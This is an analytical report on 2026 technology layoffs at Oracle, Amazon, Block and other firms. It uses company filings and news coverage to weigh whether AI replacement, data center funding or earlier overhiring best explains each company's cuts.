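Oracle made its most explicit statement in its March 10 results, three weeks before the emails. Oracle (2026) told investors that AI coding tools had become so efficient that it was reorganizing its product developers into smaller groups, and that the tools let it build "more software in less time with fewer people". The next day Oracle raised the expected cost of its restructuring plan from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion, according to Parameter, which described AI as the "primary catalyst". Oracle had made a narrower claim, about programmers only, and it was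 also planning to dismiss salespeople and consultants.

Oracle's March 31 emails to employees gave a vaguer reason for the cuts, a "broader organisational change", according to The Next Web. In a letter to Missouri officials the same day, Oracle (2026) wrote that its Kansas City campus would stay open and that it expected the layoffs there to be permanent. When Oracle (2026) announced record profits in June, it attributed them partly to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter".

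The annual report is more informative, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in one. In it, Oracle acknowledged that adopting AI across its operations had already reduced its workforce. It also listed management changes, product changes, poor performance, new strategies and acquisitions as reasons for restructuring. The list does not include pandemic overhiring, the sceptics' favorite explanation. A Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026) summarized the filing fairly when it called the restructuring "partly driven" by AI.

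Oracle attributed its previous restructuring plan, from fiscal 2024, to acquisitions and "certain other operational activities". For the 2026 plan, it added the adoption of AI "across certain functions", but did not name the functions or say how many jobs the technology had made unnecessary.

The link to data center spending came mostly from outside the company. Bloomberg's March 5 report, *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (Ford, 2026), presented the layoffs as a way to manage cash during the data center expansion. According to Newswav's *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise*, Bloomberg also reported that some of the cuts would fall on job categories that Oracle expected to shrink because of AI. Those cuts would be in anticipation of AI's effects, but they were only "some" of the total, and Oracle declined to comment.

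Oracle came closest to confirming the funding explanation when it wrote in its annual report that investments in its cloud business, including cloud infrastructure, had offset some of the savings from the restructuring. Part of the money saved on staff therefore went into the business that runs the data centers, but Oracle did not say how much, or whether it had cut the jobs for that purpose.

### How data centers put pressure on the payroll

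Oracle rents computing power to AI companies, and it has to pay for much of the equipment before the rent comes in. Its contract with OpenAI alone is worth $300 billion over five years, Capacity reported. Across all customers, the revenue Oracle had under contract but had not yet earned rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in the year to May 2026.

Oracle needs buildings, chips and electricity to serve those customers. At the end of May it had committed to $260 billion of future leases, nearly all for data centers and running for 15 to 19 years. The leases last much longer than the OpenAI contract, so Oracle could still be paying for buildings after OpenAI has left. Oracle warned investors in its annual report that its leases and customer contracts typically differ in length.

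Oracle's capital expenditure rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in a year, mainly because of data centers. Its ordinary business brought in $32.0 billion in cash, so its free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $23.7 billion. In the year to February 2025, free cash flow had been $5.8 billion, according to Value the Markets' *Oracle Q3 Revenue Surges 22% Amid Strong Cloud Growth* (2026).

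Oracle covered the shortfall mainly by borrowing. It issued $43 billion of bonds during the year and raised another $5 billion from preferred stock. Its borrowings reached $130 billion, and its annual interest bill rose by $1.0 billion to $4.6 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in March that investors were still eager to buy the company's bonds, and that an offering in February had drawn far more orders than Oracle could fill. But TD Cowen had noted that insurance against an Oracle default was becoming more expensive and that US banks were pulling back from data center projects linked to the company.

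Cutting staff helps Oracle in this position because it frees cash every year without new debt. The amount is less certain, since TD Cowen's figures imply a saving of $333,000 to $400,000 per job, which looks high for a company with about two-thirds of its employees outside the US.

Oracle's accounts suggest a lower figure. The company spent about $20.4 billion on research, sales, services and administration, excluding pay in shares, and those departments had an average of roughly 121,500 employees during the year. That is about $168,000 per employee, which still overstates pay because it includes advertising, computers and outside contractors. At that rate, cutting 21,000 jobs would save about $3.5 billion a year.

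| | From Oracle's accounts | From TD Cowen's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 21,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Saving | $3.5 billion a year | $8 billion to $10 billion |
| Share of capital expenditure ($55.7 billion) | 6% | 14% to 18% |
| Share of the cash shortfall ($23.7 billion) | 15% | 34% to 42% |

Even on TD Cowen's estimate, the layoffs would not save enough to pay for the data centers, but they could cover the interest on the borrowing for them. The fixed-rate bonds that Oracle issued in fiscal 2026 cost it about $2.4 billion a year in interest, less than the lower estimate of the savings. Oracle expected to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027, and lenders deciding whether it can carry more debt will care about regular savings like these.

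Oracle does not appear to have been desperate for cash. It ended the fiscal year with $31.9 billion in cash and securities, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Some AI customers also pay for their chips in advance or supply their own, arrangements Oracle valued at $75 billion across its large contracts. The company could probably have kept the 21,000 employees for another year, but it would have had to borrow more or build less.

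### Replacement, funding or routine

If AI tools had taken over people's work, one would expect the cuts to be concentrated where the tools are most useful. But the headcounts in Oracle's annual report are lower everywhere than those it gave a year earlier.

| Line of business | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −19% |
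| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −10% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −8% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −33% |

(Oracle rounds to the nearest thousand, so the hardware percentage means little.)

Replacement by AI is most plausible in research and development, which lost 7,000 people, more than any other category. Managers told investors in March that small engineering teams using AI coding tools had built three new applications for sales and customer service, according to EarningsBeat's *Oracle Corporation earnings call summary and podcast*. This is evidence that the tools were useful, but not that they did the work of 7,000 people. Oracle also had a reason to promote the tools, because it sells AI products and its share price had fallen by about a fifth since January amid fears that AI would hurt its software business.

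Sales and marketing shrank faster than research and development, although Oracle made no comparable claim about AI in sales. Administration, where much of the work is routine paperwork, had one of the smallest reductions. CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security*, which examined LinkedIn posts by departing employees, also found cuts across products, divisions and countries. This pattern suggests a company-wide savings target more than a program of automation. Even if AI had replaced all the 7,000 developers, they would account for a third of the jobs Oracle cut.

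The need for funding explains the breadth of the cuts better than replacement by AI does, and it also explains a hiring slowdown that replacement does not. In early March Oracle began reviewing many of the open positions in its cloud division, which Newswav described as effectively slowing or freezing hiring there. Revenue from cloud infrastructure had just grown by 84% in a year. A company's fastest-growing business usually has enough work for new employees, but the company may well stop hiring there if it needs the money for chips and buildings.

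The cuts may also have been part of a routine restructuring. Oracle reorganizes often, and its older business of selling software licenses was shrinking as customers moved to the cloud. Oracle wrote in its annual report that most of the measures in the 2026 plan served its emphasis on cloud products. But restructuring cost $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with $404 million in fiscal 2024 and $299 million in fiscal 2025. If the earlier years show what Oracle would have done without the AI boom, routine restructuring accounts for about a fifth of the 2026 cost. The cloud and AI explanations also overlap, because much of Oracle's cloud growth now comes from renting out computers for AI.

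Oracle's profits make the layoffs look less necessary than they may have seemed to its managers. Its net income in the quarter to November 2025 was $6.14 billion, up 95% from $3.15 billion a year earlier, based on figures in AlphaStreet's *ORCL Earnings*. But that included a one-time pre-tax gain of $2.7 billion from selling its stake in the chip company Ampere, Oracle's finance chief said in remarks quoted in Futurum's *Oracle Q2 FY 2026*. In the following quarter, the last before the mass layoff, net income rose 27%, based on figures in SiliconANGLE's *Oracle’s cloud revenue surges 44%, easing pressure on its stock* (2026).

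Even if Oracle's profit had really doubled, the company could still have been short of cash. A company spends cash on a data center while building and equipping it, but the cost reduces profit only gradually because accountants spread it over the years of use. Oracle could therefore report record profits and spend far more than it earned in the same year. High profits are evidence against the idea that weak business forced the layoffs, but they are weak evidence about whether Oracle wanted the money for data centers.

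### Where this leaves the two sides

Oracle is a poor fit for the sceptics' argument that companies cut staff because the Federal Reserve's rate increases made debt more expensive, not because of AI. Oracle's interest bill did rise, but the company attributed the increase mainly to borrowing more, which it did to build data centers for AI. If interest rates had been one percentage point lower, Oracle would have saved $430 million a year on the $43 billion of new bonds, roughly the cost of 2,600 employees. Without the data centers, it would have had little need for most of those bonds.

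The charge of AI washing fits no better. Oracle praised its coding tools to investors, but it cited an organizational change to the people it dismissed, and the phrase "entirely AI-driven" came from RationalFX. By the counterfactual test, AI probably did cause most of the cuts, because without the AI boom Oracle would have had neither the shortfall nor the new tools. This judgment is based on the accounts and the timing, since no Oracle executive has publicly explained the layoffs that way.

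People who see the layoffs as the first wave of displacement have the bigger problem, because so much of their total depends on Oracle. If Oracle cut 18,000 jobs instead of 25,254, the AI-attributed share of RationalFX's tally falls from 47.9% to 42.6%. If only the 7,000 jobs in research and development count as work that AI took over, the share falls to about 27%. Even the 27% figure is right only if AI replaced all 7,000, they were all cut in the first quarter, and RationalFX was right about every other company on its list.

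## Amazon, ASML and Epic Games: cuts not attributed to AI

Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, the second-largest layoff of the quarter and the largest that RationalFX left off its AI list. Amazon's account of how AI related to its headcount had changed several times in the previous seven months.

### What Amazon told staff and investors

In June 2025 Andy Jassy sent employees a memo about generative AI, which Amazon published. Most of it described products, but he also wrote that the company would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in others, and that he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years". He added that the net effect was hard to know, and that many of the AI agents he had in mind did not exist yet. A layoff based on that forecast would be made in anticipation of efficiency gains from AI.

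On October 28 Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. In her message, which Amazon also published, she wrote that the company was removing layers of management and moving resources to its "biggest bets". To explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, she pointed to AI, "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet". She argued that AI lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon had to become leaner to keep up. She did not claim that AI would do the work of the people losing their jobs. Axios reflected this ambiguity in its headline, *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025).

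Two days later, Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*, took him to mean that the employees were a poor cultural fit. His full answer, quoted by Duffy in *Amazon says it didn't cut 14,000 people because of money*, was about structure. He said Amazon had ended up with "a lot more layers" as it added staff, sites and lines of business. According to GeekWire, he argued that extra managers weaken the authority of the people who do the actual work.

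Galetti announced the 16,000 cuts on January 28, 2026, in a message on Amazon's website (Amazon, 2026). She again cited "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", but this time she did not mention AI. She said that many teams had settled their reorganizations in October and that others had not finished until January. GeekWire had noted in October that the total could reach 30,000, and it did. The two rounds therefore look like one program, in which case Jassy's October denial also applies to the January cuts, unless Amazon changed its reasons in between.

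Galetti also wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan". Amazon has since made several smaller cuts. In July it cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence group (KIRO 7, *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group*, 2026). In October it cut hundreds of jobs in its retail business, and on December 1 it cut fewer than 1,000 in teams that included Kindle, books and human resources (Betz, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, 2026). In December it still blamed bureaucracy, which it now explicitly traced to pandemic hiring (Grace L., *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, 2026). Microsoft, by contrast, had named rising AI investment as one reason for its own cuts.

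### Which statement a tally should follow

Journalists explained Amazon's layoffs differently depending on which statements they chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) mentioned both Amazon's plans for AI and the growth of its workforce during the pandemic. DW stressed the pandemic hiring. Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending* presented the cuts as a way to pay for AI, a motive Amazon had not given. Fortune's short profile *Beth Galetti* described the 30,000 layoffs as part of an upheaval "caused by the rise of generative AI".

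A tally of employers' stated reasons should use what the employer said about the specific layoff. Jassy's memo came seven months before Amazon's January cuts and did not refer to any particular jobs. Classifying the cuts by the memo means guessing at Amazon's motives, and even a good guess is not a stated reason. The 16,000 cuts therefore don't belong in the AI group. The drawback of this rule is that a company can decide how its layoffs are classified by how it explains them.

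RationalFX seems to have followed the rule, at least at first. In its February release, which IT Edge News (2026) printed, it counted 30,700 tech layoffs, with only 1,430 confirmed as AI-related, so the smaller figure cannot have included Amazon's cuts. It was much less careful in the accompanying text, which described market leaders as restructuring around automation and "AI-driven efficiency". The firm's analyst, Alan Cohen, also called Jassy's vision for Amazon "AI-augmented". Yet RationalFX concluded in the same release that the early layoffs owed more to "operational tightening" than to automation.

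### The case for AI at Amazon

The best textual evidence linking Amazon's January cuts to AI is a little-noticed sentence in Galetti's October message. Looking ahead to 2026, she referred to Jassy's comments from earlier in the year and wrote that Amazon expected to find more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". Jassy had used the phrase "efficiency gains" about AI in his June memo. Galetti's sentence announced the January cuts in advance, so it ties them to that memo more closely than her January message does. The shared phrase is still weak evidence, because companies that cut staff routinely talk about efficiency.

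Amazon's spending also suggests a link to AI. Zillman reported that its planned capital expenditure for 2026 was 60% above 2025. That is an increase of about $75 billion. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $300,000 a year, which is probably a high estimate, cutting them would save $9 billion a year, or about an eighth of the increase. Galetti's remark about moving resources to the biggest bets fits the funding explanation, although she did not say which bets. Jassy's claim that the cuts were not financially driven contradicts that explanation.

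The jobs Amazon cut are a third piece of evidence, because they only partly fit the official explanation. If Amazon was mainly removing managers, most of the jobs on the lists should be management jobs. But more than half of nearly 2,200 Amazon layoffs in Washington state were in core product and engineering roles, according to a 2026 GeekWire story linked from *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026). Schlosser's own count, from August, ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president. AI tools are strongest in engineering, but engineering roles include engineering managers, and any cut at a technology company will hit many engineers.

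AI replacement is more plausible in the teams Amazon cut in October 2026. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that the round affected customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering. Jassy had boasted in his memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and that nearly half a million sellers were using its AI tools. But the round involved only hundreds of people and came nine months after the cuts in dispute.

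### The case for management layers

Amazon was cutting its bureaucracy well before Jassy wrote about AI and headcount. Galetti traced the campaign to a note Jassy sent in 2024 about strengthening the company's culture. Amazon had already cut 27,000 corporate jobs in 2023. Del Rey (2025), who covers the company for Fortune, wrote at the time of the June memo that Jeff Bezos had handed Jassy "a bloated and sometimes wasteful company" in 2021. Jassy therefore had reason to cut jobs whether or not AI worked.

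Amazon grew from 798,000 employees in 2019 to 1.5 million in June 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company's 14,000 Job Cuts*. Most of them work in warehouses, so that growth is little evidence of whether the offices were overstaffed. Corporate headcount, which is more relevant, tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to GeekWire, citing The Information. Entrepreneur put it at about 350,000 in 2025.

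If corporate staff was also near 350,000 in 2022, Amazon had added more than 230,000 office jobs in five years. The 57,000 corporate cuts of 2023, October 2025 and January 2026 would reverse about a quarter of that growth, so overhiring could explain all of them. But some of the hiring came before the pandemic, and a fast-growing business needs more people, so the number of surplus jobs cannot be determined from these figures.

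Excess management layers explain why Amazon wanted a smaller office workforce, but they don't explain the timing as well. The company had known about them for years and had already made one large cut, yet it waited until late 2025 to make a bigger one. Galetti's October argument that AI had made being slow more harmful would account for the delay, as would a wish to save money ahead of a record investment budget. Neither explanation involves software doing the work of the people who left.

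Amazon's cuts therefore seem to be mostly a correction of earlier growth, though AI may have hastened or enlarged them. No public evidence supports an estimate of how many of the cuts AI caused. Attributing all 16,000 to AI would raise RationalFX's AI share to 68.3% on the basis of suspicion alone. Oracle's admission about AI and its cash shortfall would have been a better reason to treat Oracle and Amazon differently than the one RationalFX gave.

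### Four companies with other reasons

ASML announced its cuts on the same day as Amazon. ASML (2026) reported record sales of €32.7 billion for 2025 and a net profit of €9.6 billion, 27% more than the year before. It raised its dividend and said it would buy back up to €12 billion of its shares. Much of this success came from chipmakers ordering its machines to meet the demand for AI chips.

ASML (2026) told staff that its engineers had complained about slow procedures that kept them from engineering. The company wanted to assign most of them to a single product instead of moving them between projects, which would make some roles unnecessary, mainly in leadership. It expected a net loss of about 1,700 positions in its technology and IT departments, after creating new engineering jobs. Bloomberg's *ASML Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs to Reduce Management Layers* (2026) put the reduction at about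 4% of staff. ASML would hardly have added engineering jobs if it believed AI could replace its engineers. AI might still have played some part in the IT department, but ASML wrote much less about that department.

Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, was in a weaker position. Ericsson (2026) announced on January 15 that it might cut about 1,600 jobs in Sweden to lower its costs, and did not mention AI. The cuts would affect roughly one in eight of its Swedish employees, whom Eurofound numbered at about 12,600. Phone companies had slowed their spending on 5G networks and US tariffs had raised Ericsson's costs, according to The Star's *Ericsson plans to shed 1,600 jobs in Sweden* (2026). Fierce Network's *Ericsson job cuts to continue as RAN growth stalls* reported that chief executive Börje Ekholm called demand for mobile networks "flattish" and expected more cuts after a reduction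 of 5,000 in the past year. Ericsson could still afford its first share buyback, worth 15 billion kronor ($1.66 billion), according to TelecomTV's *Ericsson CEO eyes defence, AI-fuelled growth*.

RationalFX listed 1,900 cuts at Ericsson, 300 more than the company announced. It may have included the roughly 300 jobs that, according to Total Telecom, Ericsson planned to cut in Spain in the summer of 2025, which would belong in the 2025 count. The extra 300 could also have come from one of Ericsson's other efficiency measures, which the company had said it would not announce separately.

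The lighting and sensor maker ams OSRAM (2026) announced a program called "Simplify" on February 10 to save €200 million a year by fiscal 2028, affecting about 2,000 of its roughly 19,700 employees. The company was selling businesses to reduce its debt. It had just sold a sensor unit to the chipmaker Infineon for €570 million and expected "stranded costs", which are overheads that remain after the business they supported is sold. Its revenue fell 3% in 2025, to €3.32 billion, according to Evertiq's *ams Osram to cut 2,000 jobs under new savings programme* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the company made an adjusted net loss of €72 million.

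In its February release, RationalFX cited ams OSRAM as further proof that restructuring, not financial distress, caused the year's tech layoffs. ams OSRAM's results had improved, but it was selling divisions and still losing money, so it is poor evidence that healthy companies are cutting staff.

Of the three companies, Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, denied most bluntly that AI caused its layoffs. On March 24 its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, told staff that Epic was laying off more than 1,000 people because players had been spending less time on Fortnite since 2025 and the company was spending "significantly more than we're making". In the note, published as Epic Games' *Today's layoffs* (2026), he also listed more than $500 million of other savings, including on marketing and contractors. He brought up AI "since it's a thing now", writing that the layoffs "aren't related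 to AI" and that if AI made developers more productive, Epic would want as many good developers as it could get.

Epic's history supports Sweeney's explanation. The company cut about 830 people, 16% of its staff, in September 2023, and he said then too that Fortnite was earning less, according to GamesBeat's *Epic Games lays off over 1,000 employees, citing Fortnite downturn* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the shortfall, because Epic is privately held and does not publish full accounts. But chief executives rarely falsely claim that their main product is losing its audience.

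| Company | Announced cut | Stated reason | Financial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30,000 in two rounds, about 9% of corporate staff | Layers, bureaucracy, culture | Growing, with record investment |
| ASML | 1,700, about 4% of staff | Slow procedures, too many managers | Record profit |
| Ericsson | 1,600, about 13% of Swedish staff | Costs | Flat market, first share buyback |
| ams OSRAM | 2,000, about 10% of staff | Savings program after selling businesses | Falling revenue, net loss |
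| Epic Games | More than 1,000 | Fewer people playing Fortnite | Spending more than it earned |

The three European entries also show a weakness in the layoff counts, which can include planned cuts before they happen. ASML and Ericsson still had to negotiate their proposed cuts with unions, and ams OSRAM's savings program runs for years. RationalFX nonetheless counted all 5,600 of these jobs, 18% of its February total, as layoffs "recorded so far". Many of the people affected were still at work when the quarter ended.

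### Profits and denials as evidence

ASML cut managers during the best year in its history, for reasons common to large organizations, while it hired engineers. It is a clear counterexample to the argument, often made by people who see the layoffs as displacement, that a thriving company has no need to save money, so machines must be doing the work of the people it lets go. Chris Martin, a researcher at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Zillman that, to raise their profits further, healthy companies were still shedding people they had hired when competition for talent was intense.

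The other companies are weaker evidence for this point. Epic and ams OSRAM were short of money, so they show only that ordinary financial trouble continued during the AI boom. Ericsson falls somewhere in between. Amazon is not a neutral comparison because its reasons for the cuts are disputed. One good counterexample is enough to show that layoffs at a profitable company do not prove that AI displaced workers, but it does not show how often profitable companies cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. This sample could not show that either, because the companies were chosen for not blaming AI.

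Their explanations need the same scrutiny as Oracle's. Only Amazon and Epic denied that AI was the reason. ASML, Ericsson and ams OSRAM did not mention it, which is weaker evidence. A denial can also benefit the company that makes it. Jassy had asked Amazon's employees to experiment with AI and find ways to do more with smaller teams, and they would have been less willing if they thought colleagues had just lost their jobs to it. Epic sells software to game developers, who would not want to hear that AI had made developers unnecessary. On the other hand, Amazon also sells AI tools to businesses, and it could have promoted them by saying that AI had replaced 30,000 jobs. Its denial is somewhat more believable because it did not do so.

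Amazon's case is also hard for the sceptics to explain. If investors reward companies for blaming AI, Amazon could have used Jassy's memo to do so, but it talked about bureaucracy instead. In mid-February RationalFX could confirm an AI link for fewer than 5% of the year's tech layoffs. Altman complained on March 11 that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, but Amazon, the largest company to have made layoffs that year, was not.

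## Block: a chief executive who said AI made the staff unnecessary

Block, which owns the payment service Square and the money app Cash App, attributed its layoffs to AI, which Amazon had avoided doing. On February 26, 2026, chief executive Jack Dorsey announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000, saying that AI tools let a much smaller team do more. He called the cut "nearly half", but it was about 41% of the 10,205 employees listed in Morningstar's company profile, *Block Inc*. Block's 4,000 job cuts were almost a third of those outside Oracle that RationalFX attributed to AI.

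### What Dorsey told shareholders and staff

Dorsey said the business was healthy. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* he called 2025 "a strong year", and the accounts support this. Year-on-year growth in gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) rose from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the fourth. He said he made the cut because AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company". He thought most companies were late to realize this and predicted that the majority would make similar changes within a year.

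That prediction covers the period up to February 2027. Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts has risen in 2026, but by far less than it would have if most companies were making cuts on Block's scale.

Taken literally, Dorsey's words described replacement. In *Don't freak out*, an analysis for CNN, Morrow contrasted Block with employers that cut staff in anticipation of AI savings, because Block said it had adopted the tools first. Dorsey's note to staff was less clear. According to eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*, he wrote that he could either "cut gradually over months or years as this shift plays out" or act at once, which suggests that AI was not yet doing all the work. He also told shareholders that a company of Block's new size had "no excuse for being slow", which fits Riemer's account of managers who cut first.

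The need to fund AI spending and lost demand explain little of Block's layoffs. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its first-quarter shareholder letter, shows that the company spent only $154 million on property and equipment in the year to March 2026, so it had no data center bill on the scale of Oracle's. It had also spent $2.3 billion buying back its own shares in 2025, and its sales were growing. The dispute over Block is therefore mainly about whether AI took over the work or the company had too many people to begin with.

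### The evidence that AI was doing the work

Block began developing its own AI agent, goose, in early 2024. It runs on top of large language models and carries out tasks such as writing code and drafting emails. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, told Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that employees had used goose for about 18 months by the time of the layoffs. She gave the example of a model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that time.

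On the day of the announcement, Block told investors that production code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40% since September. With a 40% increase, a company needs 29% fewer engineers to ship the same amount of code. If engineers did nothing but ship code, that would justify a large cut in engineering, but a smaller one than the 41% Block made across the company. Block gave investors no similar figure for other employees. Ahuja also acknowledged that only some of the automation projects were "nearly fully rolled out" and others were at an earlier stage.

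The figures Dorsey published in May were much stronger. By mid-April, the average engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many production code changes as in January. Dismissing the less productive engineers would raise that average even if nobody worked faster. But if Block cut engineers by 41%, the same share as its whole workforce, the total number of changes still rose by almost half. The number of changes is a crude measure, since AI agents can produce many small ones and customers may not benefit from any of them. The increase still makes it unlikely that software development slowed after the cut.

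AI had not made the remaining engineers unnecessary either. In early April, Block's coding agent, Builderbot, made 15% of production code changes almost without human help. Dorsey said in a statement in Pulse 2.0 that by June AI agents "helped write and review" nearly all production code changes. Such help can reduce the number of engineers a company needs, but the size of the reduction depends on how long people still spend on each change.

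Block did not break the cut down by role in its February remarks to investors, but its spending gives some indication. Product development costs, excluding restructuring and similar charges, were 9% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, mainly because Block spent less on personnel, while it expanded its field sales team. Ahuja told Estrada that managers had set out to protect compliance, risk control and platform reliability, and that Block would keep hiring salespeople and AI engineers. If AI coding tools were behind the layoffs, one would expect Block to cut developers while adding salespeople, as it did.

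Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who had joined Block to build AI and lost her job weeks later. Her dismissal fits less well with Ahuja's description of the restructuring as a "two-year journey" and not an overnight decision, because a company that had long known which jobs it would cut would probably not have hired her. However, a single case may also be an administrative mistake.

Some former employees did not believe the AI explanation. Aaron Zamost, who ran communications at Square from 2015 to 2020, asked in a New York Times essay whether AI was a "convenient and flashy new cover" for ordinary downsizing, according to Futurism's *Block Bloat*. He knew the company well but left before goose existed. An extract in beSpacific's *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem* describes employees filling the screen with thumbs-down emojis at a company meeting after the announcement.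 This is good evidence that they were angry, but it doesn't show much about whether the tools worked.

### The evidence for overhiring

Block's workforce more than tripled during the pandemic, from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022, according to figures from a user on X that The Decoder cited. An earlier version of Morningstar's profile of Block listed 11,372 employees, apparently for the end of 2024. The later figure of 10,205 appears to be for the end of 2025.

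| Date | Employees | Annual gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 3,900 | about $500,000 |
| December 2022 | 12,500 | about $500,000 |
| End of 2024 | 11,372 | about $780,000 |
| End of 2025 | 10,205 | about $1.0 million |
| After the February 2026 cut | just under 6,000 | about $2.1 million (forecast for 2026) |

(The first two profit figures are Ahuja's. The others divide Block's reported or forecast gross profit by its headcount.)

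Block added 8,600 people in the three years to December 2022. By the end of 2025 it had reversed about 27% of that growth, and the February cut reversed another 49%. That left Block about 50% larger than before the pandemic. Ahuja put peak headcount at around 13,000, which barely changes the result.

Block began cutting staff before AI could explain the cuts. In November 2023 it set a limit of 12,000 employees, The Decoder reported, and early the next year it cut about 1,000 jobs. In July 2024 Dorsey abolished the separate business units and grouped employees by function, such as engineering or sales, according to Fortune (2024). More layoffs followed that autumn, including at Tidal, Block's music service (Hays, 2024, *Jack Dorsey’s Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal*). Less than three weeks before the announcement of February 26, managers were warning hundreds of employees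 during annual reviews that they might lose their jobs, according to *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026).

Dorsey conceded part of the sceptics' case. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*, he wrote that Block "over-hired during covid" because he had wrongly built separate organizations for Square and Cash App. He said the company had corrected this in mid-2024, and that critics were overlooking the complexity it had taken on by expanding into lending and banking. The technology writer Om Malik (2026) thought this admission discredited the AI explanation within hours of the announcement. He called AI a "convenient narrative" that hid overhiring and weak financial discipline.

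Malik goes too far, because a company can have overhired in 2021 and still have found in 2026 that AI let it manage with fewer people. But Dorsey's claim to have corrected the problem is also doubtful. At the end of 2024, months after the reorganization, Block was only 9% smaller than at its peak. If two parallel organizations had created many duplicate jobs, many of the people in those jobs were probably still there.

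Ahuja answered the charge of overhiring by telling Estrada that gross profit per employee had stayed near $500,000 while Block was hiring quickly, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Briefly's *Jack Dorsey's mea culpa on Block layoffs* put it at about $500,000 until 2024, but Block's accounts support Ahuja's figures. At the 2019 ratio, Block's 2025 gross profit would have supported about 20,700 employees, twice the actual number, so by that measure the company was no longer overstaffed when it made the layoffs.

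The standard is generous, however. Block counts losses on bad loans among its operating expenses, so they do not reduce gross profit, and lending was its fastest-growing business. In the last quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of the increase in gross profit came from financial products, mainly Cash App loans. A lender can double its loans without doubling its staff, so a rising ratio does not show that the staff became more productive, let alone that AI was the reason. Much of the improvement had also come by 2024, when goose was new. In November 2025 Block told investors that organizing by function had been "a key driver" of its progress since 2022.

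Dorsey was also aiming for more than $2 million in gross profit per person, eWeek reported. In February, Block forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026. At $2 million per person, that works out to 6,100 people, almost exactly the workforce size he chose. Ahuja said there was no top-down percentage target and that managers had built the plan from the bottom up. Both accounts may be true, since Block could have calculated the ratio afterwards, but the match suggests that Block based the number of job cuts partly on a financial goal.

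### The share price and Dorsey's motives

Block's shares stood at $70.94 in early November, before quarterly results that disappointed investors, according to *Jack Dorsey’s Block sees nearly $2 billion in bitcoin revenue in Q3* from The Block, a cryptocurrency news site that is not part of the company. Less than four months later, they had fallen 23%. They closed at $54.53 before the announcement and reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading, according to Kurtenbach (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they rose almost 17% the next day, which puts them at about $64, still below the November price. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traced the restructuring back to 2024 and noted that the stock had lagged.

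Dorsey thus had a motive to cut costs and to present the cut as a bet on the future. That motive is not evidence of whether the tools could do the work, because a chief executive with a weak share price would also welcome tools that could. The jump in Block's share price does not prove that investors were rewarding the AI story either. On the same day, Block forecast that its adjusted operating profit would rise by 54% in 2026, and investors may have been responding to that. Separating the two effects would require comparing many companies.

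### Block after the layoffs

Block's profits grew after it cut two-fifths of its staff. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion, and adjusted operating profit, which excludes restructuring and legal charges, rose 92% to $923 million. Block again raised its forecast for the year (Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). The shares closed at $87.63 on November 4, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), 61% above their price before the layoffs.

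The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 saw these results as a sign that AI was filling the gap left by the departed staff (商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026)). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) instead credited the rise in profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Gross profit rose by about $578 million, but losses on loans and transactions rose by about $238 million, to $601.7 million, based on figures in 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). Gross profit growth, after the increase in those losses, therefore explains roughly $340 million of the $443 million rise in adjusted operating profit, and lower costs elsewhere explain the remaining $100 million or so.

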